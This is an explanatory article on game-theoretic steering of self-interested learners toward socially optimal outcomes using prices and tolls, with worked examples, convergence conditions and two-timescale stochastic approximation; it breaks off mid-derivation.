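# Steering self-interested learning agents toward a social-welfare target with a control signal

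## What does it mean to steer self-interested learners?

In the theory of learning in games, steering means guiding several self-interested learners toward a chosen collective outcome by adjusting a signal that affects their rewards or their learning updates. The learners, or players, can be people, firms or programs. Examples include households that decide when to run their appliances, devices that share a wireless channel, and drivers on a road network. Each player repeatedly changes its action to raise its own reward. A separate party, the controller, observes part of the result and sets the control signal, which is often a price per unit of use. The players remain free to choose their own actions, and the controller tries to set the signal so that their self-interested choices settle at an outcome that is good for the group.

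Without intervention, self-interested learners often settle on an outcome with lower social welfare than they could have reached. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) attributes this loss to externalities, the effects of a player's action on everyone else that the player's own reward leaves out. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulates a simple case in which an agent could choose a fast action that polluted. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. When it learned only from its own reward, it overwhelmingly chose the fast action, and pollution accumulated. A simple subsidy led it to reduce its pollution, and average social welfare rose.

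Economists have long studied rules for selfish agents in mechanism design, where the agents typically report private information to a designer. In *Learning to Control Unknown Strongly Monotone Games* (Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos, 2024), the controller instead receives no reports and observes only a measurement of the agents' joint behaviour. The agents are still learning while the signal changes, and the controller usually does not know their rewards. Papers on the subject also call the controller a manager, planner, operator, designer or mediator.

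### Rewards, equilibrium and welfare

In each round of a repeated game, every player picks an action, receives a reward that depends on everybody's actions, and updates its action for the next round. Actions are continuous when they are quantities, such as kilowatts or transmission power. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016) point out in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* that games where players choose from a short list also fit this description if a player's action is the set of probabilities with which it picks each item.

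A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no player gains by changing its own action alone. Write rᵢ for the reward of player i, xᵢ for its action and x₋ᵢ for the actions of all the others. Then x\* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every action xᵢ open to it,

rᵢ(x\*ᵢ, x\*₋ᵢ) ≥ rᵢ(xᵢ, x\*₋ᵢ).

Suppose that each player's reward is concave in its own action, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the last, and that the equilibrium is not at the edge of the allowed range. The condition then simplifies to the slope of each player's reward with respect to its own action being zero, which is easy to check.

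Social welfare is the collective objective, usually the sum of the players' rewards. Payments between the players and the controller cancel out, because one side receives what the other pays. Some papers minimise a social cost instead, which changes only the sign.

A two-player usage game, this reference's own example, puts numbers on the gap between equilibrium and optimum. The players share a facility. Player 1 uses x₁ units, player 2 uses x₂ units, and their rewards are

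r₁ = x₁(20 − 1.5x₁ − x₂) and r₂ = x₂(20 − 1.5x₂ − x₁).

A unit is worth 20 when the facility is empty and less as either player uses more of it. This structure resembles the Cournot competition that Mertikopoulos and Zhou use as an illustration, in which firms choose quantities and every firm's output lowers the common price.

Player 1 treats x₂ as given and looks at the slope of its own reward, 20 − 3x₁ − x₂. Player 2 does the same with 20 − 3x₂ − x₁. At equilibrium both slopes are zero. Subtracting one equation from the other gives x₁ = x₂, and then 20 = 4x₁, so each player uses 5 units. Each earns 5 × (20 − 7.5 − 5) = 37.5, and welfare is 75.

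To find the optimum, add the rewards first:

W = 20(x₁ + x₂) − 1.5(x₁² + x₂²) − 2x₁x₂.

The slope of W in x₁ is 20 − 3x₁ − 2x₂. Setting this and the matching slope in x₂ to zero gives 20 = 5x₁, so each player should use 4 units. Each then earns 4 × (20 − 6 − 4) = 40, and welfare is 80. The two calculations differ only in that welfare falls by an extra x₂ for each unit player 1 adds. That unit makes player 2's usage less valuable, and player 1's own reward does not include this loss.

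Both players would be better off at 4 units than at 5, but an agreement to use 4 would not hold with nothing to enforce it. If player 2 keeps to it, player 1's best reply is 16/3, about 5.33 units, which raises its reward from 40 to 42.7 and cuts player 2's to 34.7. Selfish play loses only 5 out of a possible 80 in welfare in the two-player game, but the loss can be much larger with more players. With ten such players, each losing value in proportion to the total usage of the other nine, selfish play yields a welfare of about 42, compared with a possible 95.

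### Adding a price

Suppose now that the controller charges each player a price a per unit of usage. Player i maximises rᵢ − a·xᵢ, and the slope it cares about becomes 20 − a − 3xᵢ − xⱼ, where j is the other player. Setting both slopes to zero gives the equilibrium usage

x₁ = x₂ = (20 − a)/4.

At a price of 0, each player uses 5 units, which is the selfish outcome. A price of 4 leads each to use 4 units, which is the optimum, because the price equals the harm that one more unit of either player's usage does to the other at that point. The steered equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium of the game with the price included. No player gains by leaving it, so it needs no further enforcement.

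At this price, each player pays 16 and keeps 24, less than the 37.5 it had before any steering. Welfare is still 80, counting the 32 that the controller collects. Whether the players end up better off depends on what the controller does with that money. If it returns 16 to each player regardless of usage, each ends up with 40.

Charges of this form are the simplest a controller can use, and they work by changing marginal costs, as *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) notes. The price can differ between players, and a negative price is a subsidy.

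### Gradient play, and why a price is also an update term

So far the players have jumped straight to equilibrium. Real learners get there by steps, and the simplest rule for taking them is gradient play: each player moves its action a small distance in the direction that raises its own reward. In the usage game without a price, one step is

xᵢ ← xᵢ + η(20 − 3xᵢ − xⱼ),

where η is the step size. Let η be 0.1 and let both players start at zero. Their usage goes to 2, then 3.2, then 3.92, and the remaining distance to 5 shrinks by two fifths at each step. A player needs to know only the slope of its own reward at the current point. It need not know the other player's reward, or even that there is another player.

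With the price in place, the slope of rᵢ − a·xᵢ is the slope of rᵢ minus a, so the step becomes

xᵢ ← xᵢ + η(20 − 3xᵢ − xⱼ − a).

The price becomes a constant that the player subtracts in its update. From the selfish equilibrium at 5, a price of 4 moves usage to 4.6, then 4.36, then 4.22, on its way to 4. Subtracting 4 directly from the update, with no money involved, produces the same path. Papers can therefore describe the control signal as acting on either rewards or updates, and the mathematics is the same. Chandak and colleagues consider both interpretations. The linear term can be a real price per use of a resource, or a number that a cooperative device computes for itself from a broadcast signal, as when an engineer programs the rule into Wi-Fi equipment.

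The equivalence applies only to how gradient-following learners move, not to their incentives. When every player uses 4 units, a selfish player that pays no price could earn 2.7 more by using 5.33, so it has an incentive to drop the extra term from its update. Actually charging the price removes that incentive, because using 5.33 units would leave the player with 21.3 after payment, less than the 24 it keeps by using 4. A signal in the update therefore requires either a controller with some control over the players' software or players that cooperate, whereas a signal in the reward works even on players that care only about their reward.

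### Strong monotonicity

Gradient play does not always converge. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, compare two small games. In the first, player 1 earns −x₁x₂ and player 2 earns x₁x₂. The only equilibrium is at zero, but players who follow their gradients circle it forever at a constant distance. In the second, player 1 earns x₂²/2 − x₁²/2 and player 2 earns the negative of that. The equilibrium is again at zero, but gradient play converges straight to it at a geometric rate.

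The property that separates the two games is strong monotonicity. Collect the players' own-reward slopes into one vector F(x), with the slope of r₁ in x₁ first, then the slope of r₂ in x₂, and so on. The game is strongly monotone if there is a number μ > 0 such that, for any two action profiles x and y,

⟨y − x, F(y) − F(x)⟩ ≤ −μ‖y − x‖².

The angle brackets denote the inner product (multiply matching entries and add), and ‖y − x‖ is the ordinary distance between the profiles. If two copies of the game start at x and y, and the players in both follow their gradients in continuous time, the left-hand side is the rate at which half the squared distance between the copies changes. The inequality makes this rate at most −μ times the squared distance, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). Chandak, in slides for *Learning to Control Unknown Strongly Monotone Games*, describes these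 games as the many-player version of strongly concave functions, which have a single peak that uphill steps always lead to.

The equilibrium is unique because if F were zero at two different profiles, the left-hand side would be zero and the right-hand side negative, which is impossible. With a little more work, the argument extends to equilibria at the edge of the allowed range. Convergence also follows, because if one of the copies starts at the equilibrium, it stays there, and the other must approach it from any starting point. These results go back to *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965), which proved uniqueness under a slightly weaker condition and showed that a natural system of adjustment equations is globally stable around the equilibrium.

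The usage game belongs to this class. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between two usage profiles. The left-hand side of the inequality equals −(3d₁² + 2d₁d₂ + 3d₂²) = −2(d₁² + d₂²) − (d₁ + d₂)². This is at most −2(d₁² + d₂²), so the inequality holds with μ = 2. Many resource allocation games also belong to the class, according to *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (2026).

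A constant price a cancels out of the inequality, because F(x) − a and F(y) − a differ by exactly as much as F(x) and F(y) do. Chandak and colleagues rely on this fact. Whatever linear price the controller sets, the game stays strongly monotone with the same μ and still has exactly one equilibrium. The controller can therefore move the equilibrium without preventing the players from reaching it.

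Strong monotonicity also matters when players estimate their slopes from imperfect data, as real players do. When Lotidis and colleagues added persistent random shocks to their two games, play in the strongly monotone game hovered around the equilibrium at a typical distance equal to the size of the noise. In the circling game, the average squared distance grew without limit. Under noise that never fades, strong monotonicity therefore keeps the error bounded, which a controller can tolerate, but it does not give exact convergence.

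Some games have several equilibria, some better than others, and the controller's task is then to choose among them rather than to shift a single one. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) uses the Stag Hunt as an example. Two players earn 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets nothing and the gatherer gets 4. Both players hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both gathering. Which one the learners reach depends on where they start, and typical algorithms may miss the better one.

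### Players known only by their regret

Gradient play is one particular rule, and a controller may not know which rule its players use. A weaker description looks only at how well a player has done. Let u_t(x) be what a player would have earned in round t with action x, given what everyone else did in that round, and let x_t be the action it took. Its regret after T rounds is

R_T = max over x of Σ [u_t(x) − u_t(x_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

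Regret is the total shortfall against the best single action in hindsight. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, defines it the same way in terms of losses and explains that the usual standard for a good learner is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round goes to zero. A player that meets this standard is a no-regret player.

A player in the usage game that always uses 2 units while the other uses 5 earns 24 a round, but would have earned 37.5 by using 5. Its regret grows by 13.5 every round, so it is not a no-regret player. This comparison holds the other player's recorded actions fixed and ignores how the other would have responded to a different choice, so low regret implies nothing about foresight.

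Gradient steps meet the standard when rewards are concave. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) states the classical bound that, with suitable step sizes, regret is at most on the order of G·D·√T, where G is the largest slope the player meets and D is the width of its range of actions. The bound on average regret therefore falls in proportion to 1/√T. It holds for any sequence of concave rewards, including one that an adversary picks, so it still holds when a controller keeps changing the price.

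Low regret alone does not bring players to a Nash equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and Zhou point out that no-regret play can cycle even in simple games. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games* (2023) describes a weaker general guarantee, that the long-run frequencies of joint play approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint actions, possibly coordinated, from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. A game can have many such equilibria, some of them very poor.

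Even-Dar and colleagues proved in 2009 that in some games, which they named socially concave, average play converges if every player follows any regret-minimising procedure, though round-by-round play may not. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2024) uses this result. *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (2022) repeats the definition: a game is socially concave if some positively weighted sum of the rewards is concave and each player's reward is convex in the other players' actions. The usage game meets both conditions because its welfare function W is concave and each reward is linear, and therefore convex, in the other player's usage. A fixed price changes neither fact, so with a price of 4 the average usage of any two no-regret players tends to 4.

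### The control loop

A controller that knew the numbers 20 and 1.5 and the strength of the coupling could compute the price of 4 on paper and announce it once. Usually it knows none of them, so it has to adjust the signal while the players learn:

```
               control signal (the price a)
   CONTROLLER ------------------------------> PLAYERS
       ^                                         |
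       |                                         |  each adjusts its own
       |                                         |  usage to raise
       |                                         |  reward - a * usage
       |                                         |
       +------------- observation <--------------+
                (for example, total usage)
```

In each round, the controller broadcasts the current price, the players take a step, and the controller observes some result and revises the price. Given a target of 8 for total usage, it can raise the price whenever the total exceeds 8 and lower it whenever the total falls short. But the controller observes the total while the players are still adjusting and not yet at equilibrium, which is why most schemes have the controller move more slowly than the players.

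Versions of the problem differ in what the controller observes, what it may change, and what it assumes about the players' learning.

Controllers differ in how much they can observe. The controller of Chandak and colleagues sees only how far certain weighted totals of the players' actions are from their targets, never an individual action. The controller of Maheshwari and colleagues sees every player's current action and can query the slope of each player's cost there. The planner in Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, falls between these two. It starts without knowing the players' costs and infers them from repeated responses to its incentives. In games that unfold move by move, the controller may see each player's whole strategy, including what the player would have done in situations that never arose, or only the moves that actually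 occurred. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) treats this distinction at length. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), the mediator sees only the moves that occurred and keeps separate rounds for learning and for steering.

Setting a price per unit is only one way a controller can steer learners. Zhang, Farina and colleagues let the controller pay players but not charge them, and in some cases also advise them which action to take. Huang and colleagues let it add a bounded, non-negative reward to any action in any state of the game. Zhu and Başar (2024), in *Revisiting Game-Theoretic Control in Socio-Technical Networks*, include information and the structure of the network, alongside incentives, among the things a designer can change. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret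 Players* (2025) finds that information alone cannot always steer players to the target. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, give the controller no power over rewards, so it is an ordinary participant in the game and influences the others only through its own play.

Papers range from specifying exactly how players learn to assuming almost nothing about it. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* assumes that players switch immediately to their best response, and acknowledges that this is an idealisation. Chandak and colleagues assume gradient play with noise. Maheshwari and colleagues allow any learning rule whose resting point under a fixed price is the Nash equilibrium for that price, such as gradient steps or best responses. Zhang, Farina and colleagues assume only that regret grows more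 slowly than the number of rounds. Huang and colleagues object that low regret typically requires careful processing of a long history, whereas people rely heavily on recent experience. In their model, the players' next strategy depends only on the current strategy and the current rewards, and the controller must work out which of several candidate learning rules the players follow.

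## Which control signal makes selfish play socially optimal?

A price can steer selfish players to the best collective outcome if each player's price per unit of action equals the harm that one more unit from them would do to everyone else at that outcome. Economists call this an externality price. In the usage game it is 4, the price that moved both players from 5 units to 4.

Finding such a price is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. If x\*(a) is the steered equilibrium under a control signal a, the controller looks for the a that maximises W(x\*(a)), the welfare at that equilibrium. Zhu and Başar treat mechanism design as a kind of Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and followers respond. *An Optimization and Control Theoretic Approach to Noncooperative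 Game Design* (Alpcan, Pavel and Stefanovic, 2010) applies the same idea to engineered networks. It uses prices to make the Nash equilibrium maximise welfare or meet a quality-of-service target, for example when phones choose their transmission power.

### Mechanism design with and without reports

In classical mechanism design, the controller usually begins by asking the players what they want. The best-known scheme is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) define formally in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*. Each player reports how much it values every possible outcome, and the controller picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. In the usual version, each player then pays the loss that its presence causes the others: the highest total value they could have had without it, minus the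 total they actually get. An honest player therefore ends up with everyone's total value at the chosen outcome, minus an amount that its own report cannot affect. The controller already maximises that total, so a player cannot gain by lying, whatever the others report. One special case is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

In the usage game, a VCG controller would collect both reward functions, compute the optimum and assign 4 units to each player. Without player 1, player 2 would use 6.67 units and earn 66.7. With player 1 present, player 2 earns 40, so player 1 pays the difference of 26.7.

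The mechanism also relies on the players to carry out their assignments. Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, argues that this is unrealistic on a road network. A driver assigned a roundabout route may take a shorter one instead, and the planner cannot check when there are many drivers. The planner also cannot always find tolls that make the right route each driver's best choice regardless of what the others do. If all drivers have the same preferences, a route that is best for one of them in this sense is best for all, so they all take it, but an efficient traffic pattern usually needs them to spread out.

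In steering, the controller doesn't ask players to report their preferences or assign them actions, so it can learn what they want only from their choices. But most steering schemes assume that players respond to the current price without anticipating how the controller will react. A scheme may therefore have no protection against a player that changes its usage today to influence tomorrow's price, although VCG payments do protect against a player that lies to get a better deal.

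### Deriving the price

Let x° be the outcome with the highest welfare, and suppose that it is not at the edge of the allowed range. Welfare is the sum of the rewards, so its slope in player i's action has two parts, which must cancel at x°:

∂rᵢ/∂xᵢ + Σ ∂rⱼ/∂xᵢ = 0, summing over all players j other than i.

The first part is the effect of player i's action on its own reward, and the sum is the effect on everyone else. A selfish player that pays aᵢ per unit stops adjusting when

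∂rᵢ/∂xᵢ − aᵢ = 0.

The two conditions agree at x° if the price is

aᵢ = −Σ ∂rⱼ/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x°.

In the usage game, one more unit from player 1 lowers player 2's payoff by x₂, which is 4 at the optimum, so the formula gives the familiar price of 4. With ten players, each should use only about 0.95 units, but one more unit harms nine others, so the price rises to 8.6.

*Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) states the result in terms of costs. It defines a player's externality as the marginal social cost of its action minus the marginal cost to the player. The controller's objective can differ from the sum of the players' costs, for instance by also counting damage to outsiders. A charge per unit is enough in such games.

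### Concave welfare and a unique equilibrium

The derivation matches slopes, but a slope can also be zero at a point that isn't a maximum. This can't happen for the players if each player's reward is concave in its own action. A per-unit charge is linear in that action, so the reward stays concave with the charge included.

Welfare must be concave if the controller finds its target by looking for a point where the slopes of W are zero. Suppose that the players in the usage game interfere with each other twice as much, so that the rewards are xᵢ(20 − 1.5xᵢ − 2xⱼ). The slopes of W are both zero when each player uses 2.86 units, where welfare is 57.1, and a price of 5.7 per unit makes selfish players settle there. But if one player used 6.67 units and the other none, welfare would be 66.7. The symmetric point is a saddle, from which welfare rises as one player uses more and the other less. A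 controller that knew the true optimum could still reach it by charging nothing to the player that should use the facility and 13.3 per unit to the other.

Even with concave welfare and the correct price, the players may go elsewhere if the game has other equilibria. Maheshwari and colleagues infer a unique equilibrium from the assumption that each player's cost is strictly convex in its own action, but in general this is not enough. Take the rewards

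rᵢ = xᵢ(20 − 1.5xᵢ − 4xⱼ) − 4.5xⱼ².

Each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own action, and welfare is concave with a maximum of 20 when both players use 1 unit. At that point, an increase in either player's use harms the other at a rate of 13 per unit. With a price of 13, player i's slope is 7 − 3xᵢ − 4xⱼ, which is zero for both players at the optimum. But another equilibrium, in which one player uses 2.33 units and the other uses none, has a welfare of only 14. Gradient play drifts toward this second equilibrium. For example, if player 1 is at 1.1 and player 2 is at 0.9, player 1's slope is positive and player 2's is negative, so the gap widens.

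Strong monotonicity rules this out at any constant price, so in a strongly monotone game the controller only has to get the price right.

### Taxes and tolls

The idea of taxing externalities is usually traced to a 1920 book by the economist Arthur Pigou. *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) describes the classical Pigouvian approach as charging people for the externalities they would create at the efficient outcome, which makes that outcome an equilibrium. This is the price derived above. The approach does not establish that people who start at another outcome will reach the efficient one. Ng and colleagues also point out that the authority must know enough to price the harm quite accurately and must be able to enforce payment. They contrast this approach with cap-and-trade, in which the authority fixes the total amount of harm, issues permits for it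 and lets trading set the price. The authority must then choose the right total instead of the right price.

In traffic, the externality price has a simple form. Suppose u drivers use a street and each is delayed by c(u). One more driver is delayed by c(u) and also slows the others, adding u·c′(u) to their combined delay, where c′ is the slope of c. The driver considers only its own delay, so the toll should be u·c′(u), with time and money in the same units. Economists call this marginal-cost pricing.

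Two roads connect the same towns. One always takes an hour. The other takes c(u) = u hours when a fraction u of the drivers use it. Without a toll, everyone takes the second road, since it is never slower, and the average trip lasts an hour. If the drivers split evenly, the average is 45 minutes. At the even split, the toll u·c′(u) on the second road is worth half an hour. Travel time plus toll then equals one hour on both roads, so no driver gains by switching.

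In 1956, Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten characterised such equilibria in a traffic model using a potential function, a single function that rises whenever a driver switches to a better option. For delays, it is easier to use the negative of this function, which selfish drivers lower. On each street it equals the area under the delay curve, ∫c(z)dz from 0 to u, and the network total is the sum over streets. In the two-road example, this sum is u²/2 + (1 − u), which is lowest when u = 1, so everyone takes the second road. Total travel time, however, is u² + (1 − u), which is lowest when u = 1/2.

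The marginal-cost toll makes these two functions equal. It changes the cost of a street from c(z) to c(z) + z·c′(z), which is the slope of z·c(z). The area under the new curve from 0 to u is therefore u·c(u), the total time that drivers spend on that street. Drivers who switch routes only to lower their own cost now also reduce total travel time.

### Incentive rules in control theory

Control engineers approached the problem differently around 1980. In *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981) consider a game in which a leader announces a rule for responding to a follower's action, the follower acts, and the leader then responds according to the rule. They object to rules that simply threaten severe punishment for anything but the desired action, because carrying out the threat might also hurt the leader, so the follower might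 not believe it.

In their method, the leader first works out the pair of actions it would choose if the follower cooperated fully, and then how the follower would respond to each possible rule. Finally, it looks for a rule under which the follower's selfish response is the cooperative action. They call a problem linearly incentive-controllable if a rule that changes in proportion to the follower's deviation can do this, and they give sufficient conditions for problems with quadratic payoffs and normally distributed uncertainty. *A control-theoretic view on incentives* (Luh, Olsder and Ho, 1982) followed a year later. Control theorists still often call the leader's rule an incentive.

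Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012) give a small example in their survey *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*. The leader chooses a number u and the follower a number v. The leader wants u = 0 and v = 5, while the follower wants to minimise u² + v² − uv. If the leader commits to u = 0, the follower minimises v² and chooses 0. If the leader instead announces the rule u = 2v − 10, the follower's cost becomes 3v² − 30v + 100, which is lowest at v = 5. The follower therefore chooses 5 and the rule sets u to 0, as the leader wanted.

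The slope of 2 comes from a first-order condition much like the one behind the externality price. At the target, the follower's cost rises by 10 per unit of v and falls by 5 per unit of u. A rule that raises u by 2 for each extra unit of v makes these effects cancel, so the follower has no reason to move away from the target.

*Affine Incentive Schemes for Stochastic Systems with Dynamic Information* (Başar, 1984) proved that such a rule exists much more generally, including in problems where both sides are uncertain about the world and the leader may have private information. The rule is affine in the follower's action, meaning it is a constant plus a multiple of that action. The proof uses the set of all action pairs that the follower likes at least as much as the target, which lies on the set's boundary. If the follower's cost is strictly convex, the set has no flat sides, so a straight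 line that touches it at the target touches it nowhere else. The leader announces that line as its rule, and the target is then the follower's best point on it. The argument also requires some technical smoothness, and the leader's action must affect the follower's cost at the target, since otherwise the leader cannot influence the follower's choice there.

If the leader's action is a payment, an affine rule is a fixed sum plus a price per unit. Sanjari, Bose and Başar (2023), in *Signaling-based Robust Incentive Designs with Randomized Monitoring*, call such rules soft, in contrast to threats, under which a tiny deviation can bring a large penalty. The difference matters for steering because learners deviate constantly while they adjust.

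Başar's theorem has one leader and one follower, and the follower immediately optimises against the announced rule. Steering involves many players who also react to each other and find their responses by trial and error. According to Sanjari and colleagues, the classical theory also assumes that the leader has access to the follower's observations, actions and objective function.

### Prices that follow current play

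Sandholm combined externality pricing with a population that learns. His drivers gradually change routes in response to current delays and tolls, rather than computing an equilibrium. He assumes little about how they adjust, mainly that better routes gain users on the whole and that the population stops adjusting only at a Nash equilibrium.

The planner in Sandholm's 2002 paper knows how traffic delays each street but not how many people need to travel. It sets the toll on each street to u·c′(u), where u is the street's current traffic and c(u) is the delay, and updates the toll as traffic changes. Sandholm proved that the efficient traffic pattern is then the only equilibrium and that drivers reach it from any starting point, provided the delay curves do not bend downward too sharply. He also proved that once traffic has settled, the planner can freeze the tolls and drivers will still return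 to the efficient pattern after a disturbance. Such tolls are technically feasible. Singapore introduced congestion charges in 1975, and the electronic collection it adopted in 1998 makes it possible to vary them with traffic.

In the usage game, the controller can charge each player a variable price equal to the other's current usage. Player i's slope then becomes 20 − 3xᵢ − 2xⱼ, which is the slope of W, so each player climbs the welfare function while following only its own payoff. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at 5 units each, usage falls to 4.5, then 4.25, then 4.13, and the price falls with it toward 4. The controller never uses the value of an empty facility, which is 20 here. If that value drops to 15, the variable price moves the players to the new optimum of 3 units each, whereas a fixed price of 4 would leave them at 2.75.

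The 2004 paper extends the result to situations where people have private preferences over every action, such as when to leave for work. Sandholm splits each person's payoff into a common part, which depends on what everyone does, and a personal part, which depends only on that person's choice. The planner knows only the common part, and charges for each action the marginal harm that the action currently does to others. Sandholm proved that if the total of the common payoffs is concave, the population reaches the set of efficient outcomes from any starting point, whatever the personal preferences are. The price turns total welfare into a potential function, so every profitable adjustment raises welfare, and concavity ensures that adjustment stops only when total welfare is at its maximum. Concavity is sufficient but not necessary, and the proof also works if the priced game has a single connected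 set of equilibria for every possible mix of preferences.

A variable price can therefore stabilise an optimum that a fixed price cannot. In the earlier example, the players drifted apart under a fixed price of 13. Suppose instead that each player's price tracks the harm that player currently does, and that the players take the price as given. At 1.1 and 0.9 units, player 1's slope is now −0.4 and player 2's is 0.4, so they move back together.

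Sandholm also compares this scheme with a VCG mechanism for a very large population, where both collect the same payments at equilibrium. In the two-player usage game the payments differ, 16 against 26.7, because player 1 is large enough that player 2 would use much more of the facility if player 1 were absent. VCG does not require concavity or payoffs that split into common and personal parts. But under VCG the planner has to collect reports, compute an assignment for everyone and punish those who ignore it. With prices, people choose for themselves, and the scheme adapts when their preferences change.

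### What the controller would have to know

Sandholm's planner still has to know how each action affects everyone else's payoff. That may be reasonable for roads, where engineers can measure how traffic slows a street. It is less reasonable when firms or programs affect each other in ways that only they can observe. In the usage game, the controller needs to know that one unit of player 1's usage lowers player 2's payoff by x₂ to set the variable price.

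A fixed externality price requires even more knowledge, because its formula contains the optimum. To find the optimum, the controller must know the players' rewards. It cannot find it just by watching how they respond to a price. Suppose the controller tries a price of 3 and usage falls from 5 units each to 4.25. The controller learns that the price moves usage in the right direction, but not whether 4.25 is still too much or already too little. It needs either a target from some other source or a way to measure the harm.

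## Why should the controller adapt more slowly than the players?

The controller needs to estimate the equilibrium its signal leads to, but it measures the players while they are still moving toward it. Each change in the signal also moves that equilibrium. If the signal changes slowly enough, the players stay close to the current equilibrium and the measurements are nearly right.

### Measurements taken too early

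Suppose the controller in the usage game is given the target total usage of 8 but no information about the rewards. In each round, the players take a gradient step of size 0.1, and the controller adds the current excess over 8 to the price. Play starts at the selfish equilibrium, with total usage of 10 and a price of 0.

After two rounds the price is 4, which is correct, but total usage is still 9.6 because the players have taken only one step under a positive price. Since usage is 1.6 above the target, the controller raises the price to 5.6, and then to 6.6 and 6.8 in the next two rounds. By the fifth round usage has fallen below the target of 8, and it drops to about 7.0 before the price comes down enough to bring it back up.

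Chandak and colleagues use the term equilibrium noise for this error, the distance between current play and the equilibrium for the current signal. Unlike ordinary measurement noise, it does not average out. While the price is rising, usage is always above the level that the price will eventually produce, so every reading is too high.

The faster the price moves, the larger the error. In each round the players close two fifths of the gap between total usage and its equilibrium value. If the equilibrium total moves by a steady amount each round, the gap settles at 2.5 times that amount, because at that size the players close as much of the gap each round as the controller adds. A price that rises by 0.04 a round moves the equilibrium total by 0.02, so the reading is off by about 0.05. If the price kept rising by 2 a round, the reading would be off by 2.5, which is more than the excess the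 controller is trying to remove.

The controller could also hold the price fixed until the players settle before measuring. In the usage game, waiting ten rounds would remove more than 99% of the gap. With noisy play this becomes slow, as Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004) point out in *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*. A more accurate measurement requires averaging over more rounds, so the waits must grow longer as the controller approaches the right signal. The usual solution is to let both sides adjust in every round but give the controller much smaller steps.

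Maheshwari and colleagues add a practical reason for slow changes, which is that frequent revisions of an incentive often discourage people from taking part.

### Two step sizes

Stochastic approximation is the study of procedures that take many small steps based on noisy measurements. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed the case where two such procedures run together at different speeds, and most work on steering with a slow signal builds on that analysis. In the notation of the usage game, the two updates in round k are

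x ← x + η_k·[h(x, a) + M]

a ← a + e_k·[g(x, a) + N].

h gives the direction in which the players move. Under gradient play, player i's entry in h is 20 − 3xᵢ − xⱼ − a. g gives the controller's correction, here x₁ + x₂ − 8. M and N are random errors that have mean zero regardless of what happened before. Both updates use the actions and the signal from the start of the round.

Borkar and Pattathil (2018), in *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation*, state the conditions on the step sizes:

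Σ η_k = ∞ and Σ e_k = ∞,

Σ η_k² < ∞ and Σ e_k² < ∞,

e_k/η_k → 0.

The step sizes of both the players and the controller must have divergent sums so that each side can move far enough to reach its target. Controller steps of 1/k², for example, add up to only about 1.64. If play starts from the selfish equilibrium, the excess usage is never more than 2, so the price could never rise above 3.3.

The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum so that the noise dies away. A random error of variance 1 in round k adds η_k² to the variance of the players' position. If these contributions have a finite total, the later ones cannot push play far from where it is heading. Constant steps violate this condition, so under persistent noise play keeps hovering around the equilibrium.

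The last condition separates the two speeds. Maheshwari and colleagues note that steps of the form η_k = k^(−p) and e_k = k^(−q) satisfy all the conditions when 0.5 < p < q ≤ 1. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the players' step in round 10,000 is about 0.0040 and the controller's is about 0.00025, a ratio of 0.063. The ratio falls slowly, from 0.25 in round 100 to below 0.01 only after about 4.6 million rounds.

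Some proofs need a wider separation between the two step sizes. Chandak and colleagues require e_k²/η_k³ → 0 when they bound how fast their scheme converges. Exponents of 0.6 and 0.9 narrowly miss this condition because the ratio equals 1 in every round, while 0.6 and 0.95 would satisfy it.

### The two-stage argument

The proof looks at the same process on two clocks. On the players' clock, round k lasts η_k units of time. The players then move at speed h, while the signal moves at speed (e_k/η_k)·g, which tends to zero as long as g stays bounded. In the long run the process therefore behaves like the pair of equations

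dx/dt = h(x, a), da/dt = 0.

If the signal were frozen, the players' learning rule would take them to x\*(a), the equilibrium for that signal. The signal actually never quite stops changing, but the players' distance from the current equilibrium still goes to zero. Borkar and Pattathil give a bound on this distance that holds with high probability. The bound has a term for the starting distance that decays exponentially, terms for the noise and the players' step size, and terms proportional to e_k/η_k. These last terms correspond to the lag in the usage game, which also grew in proportion to the controller's speed.

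On the controller's clock, round k lasts e_k units. Its update can be split as follows:

a ← a + e_k·g(x\*(a), a) + e_k·[g(x, a) − g(x\*(a), a)] + e_k·N.

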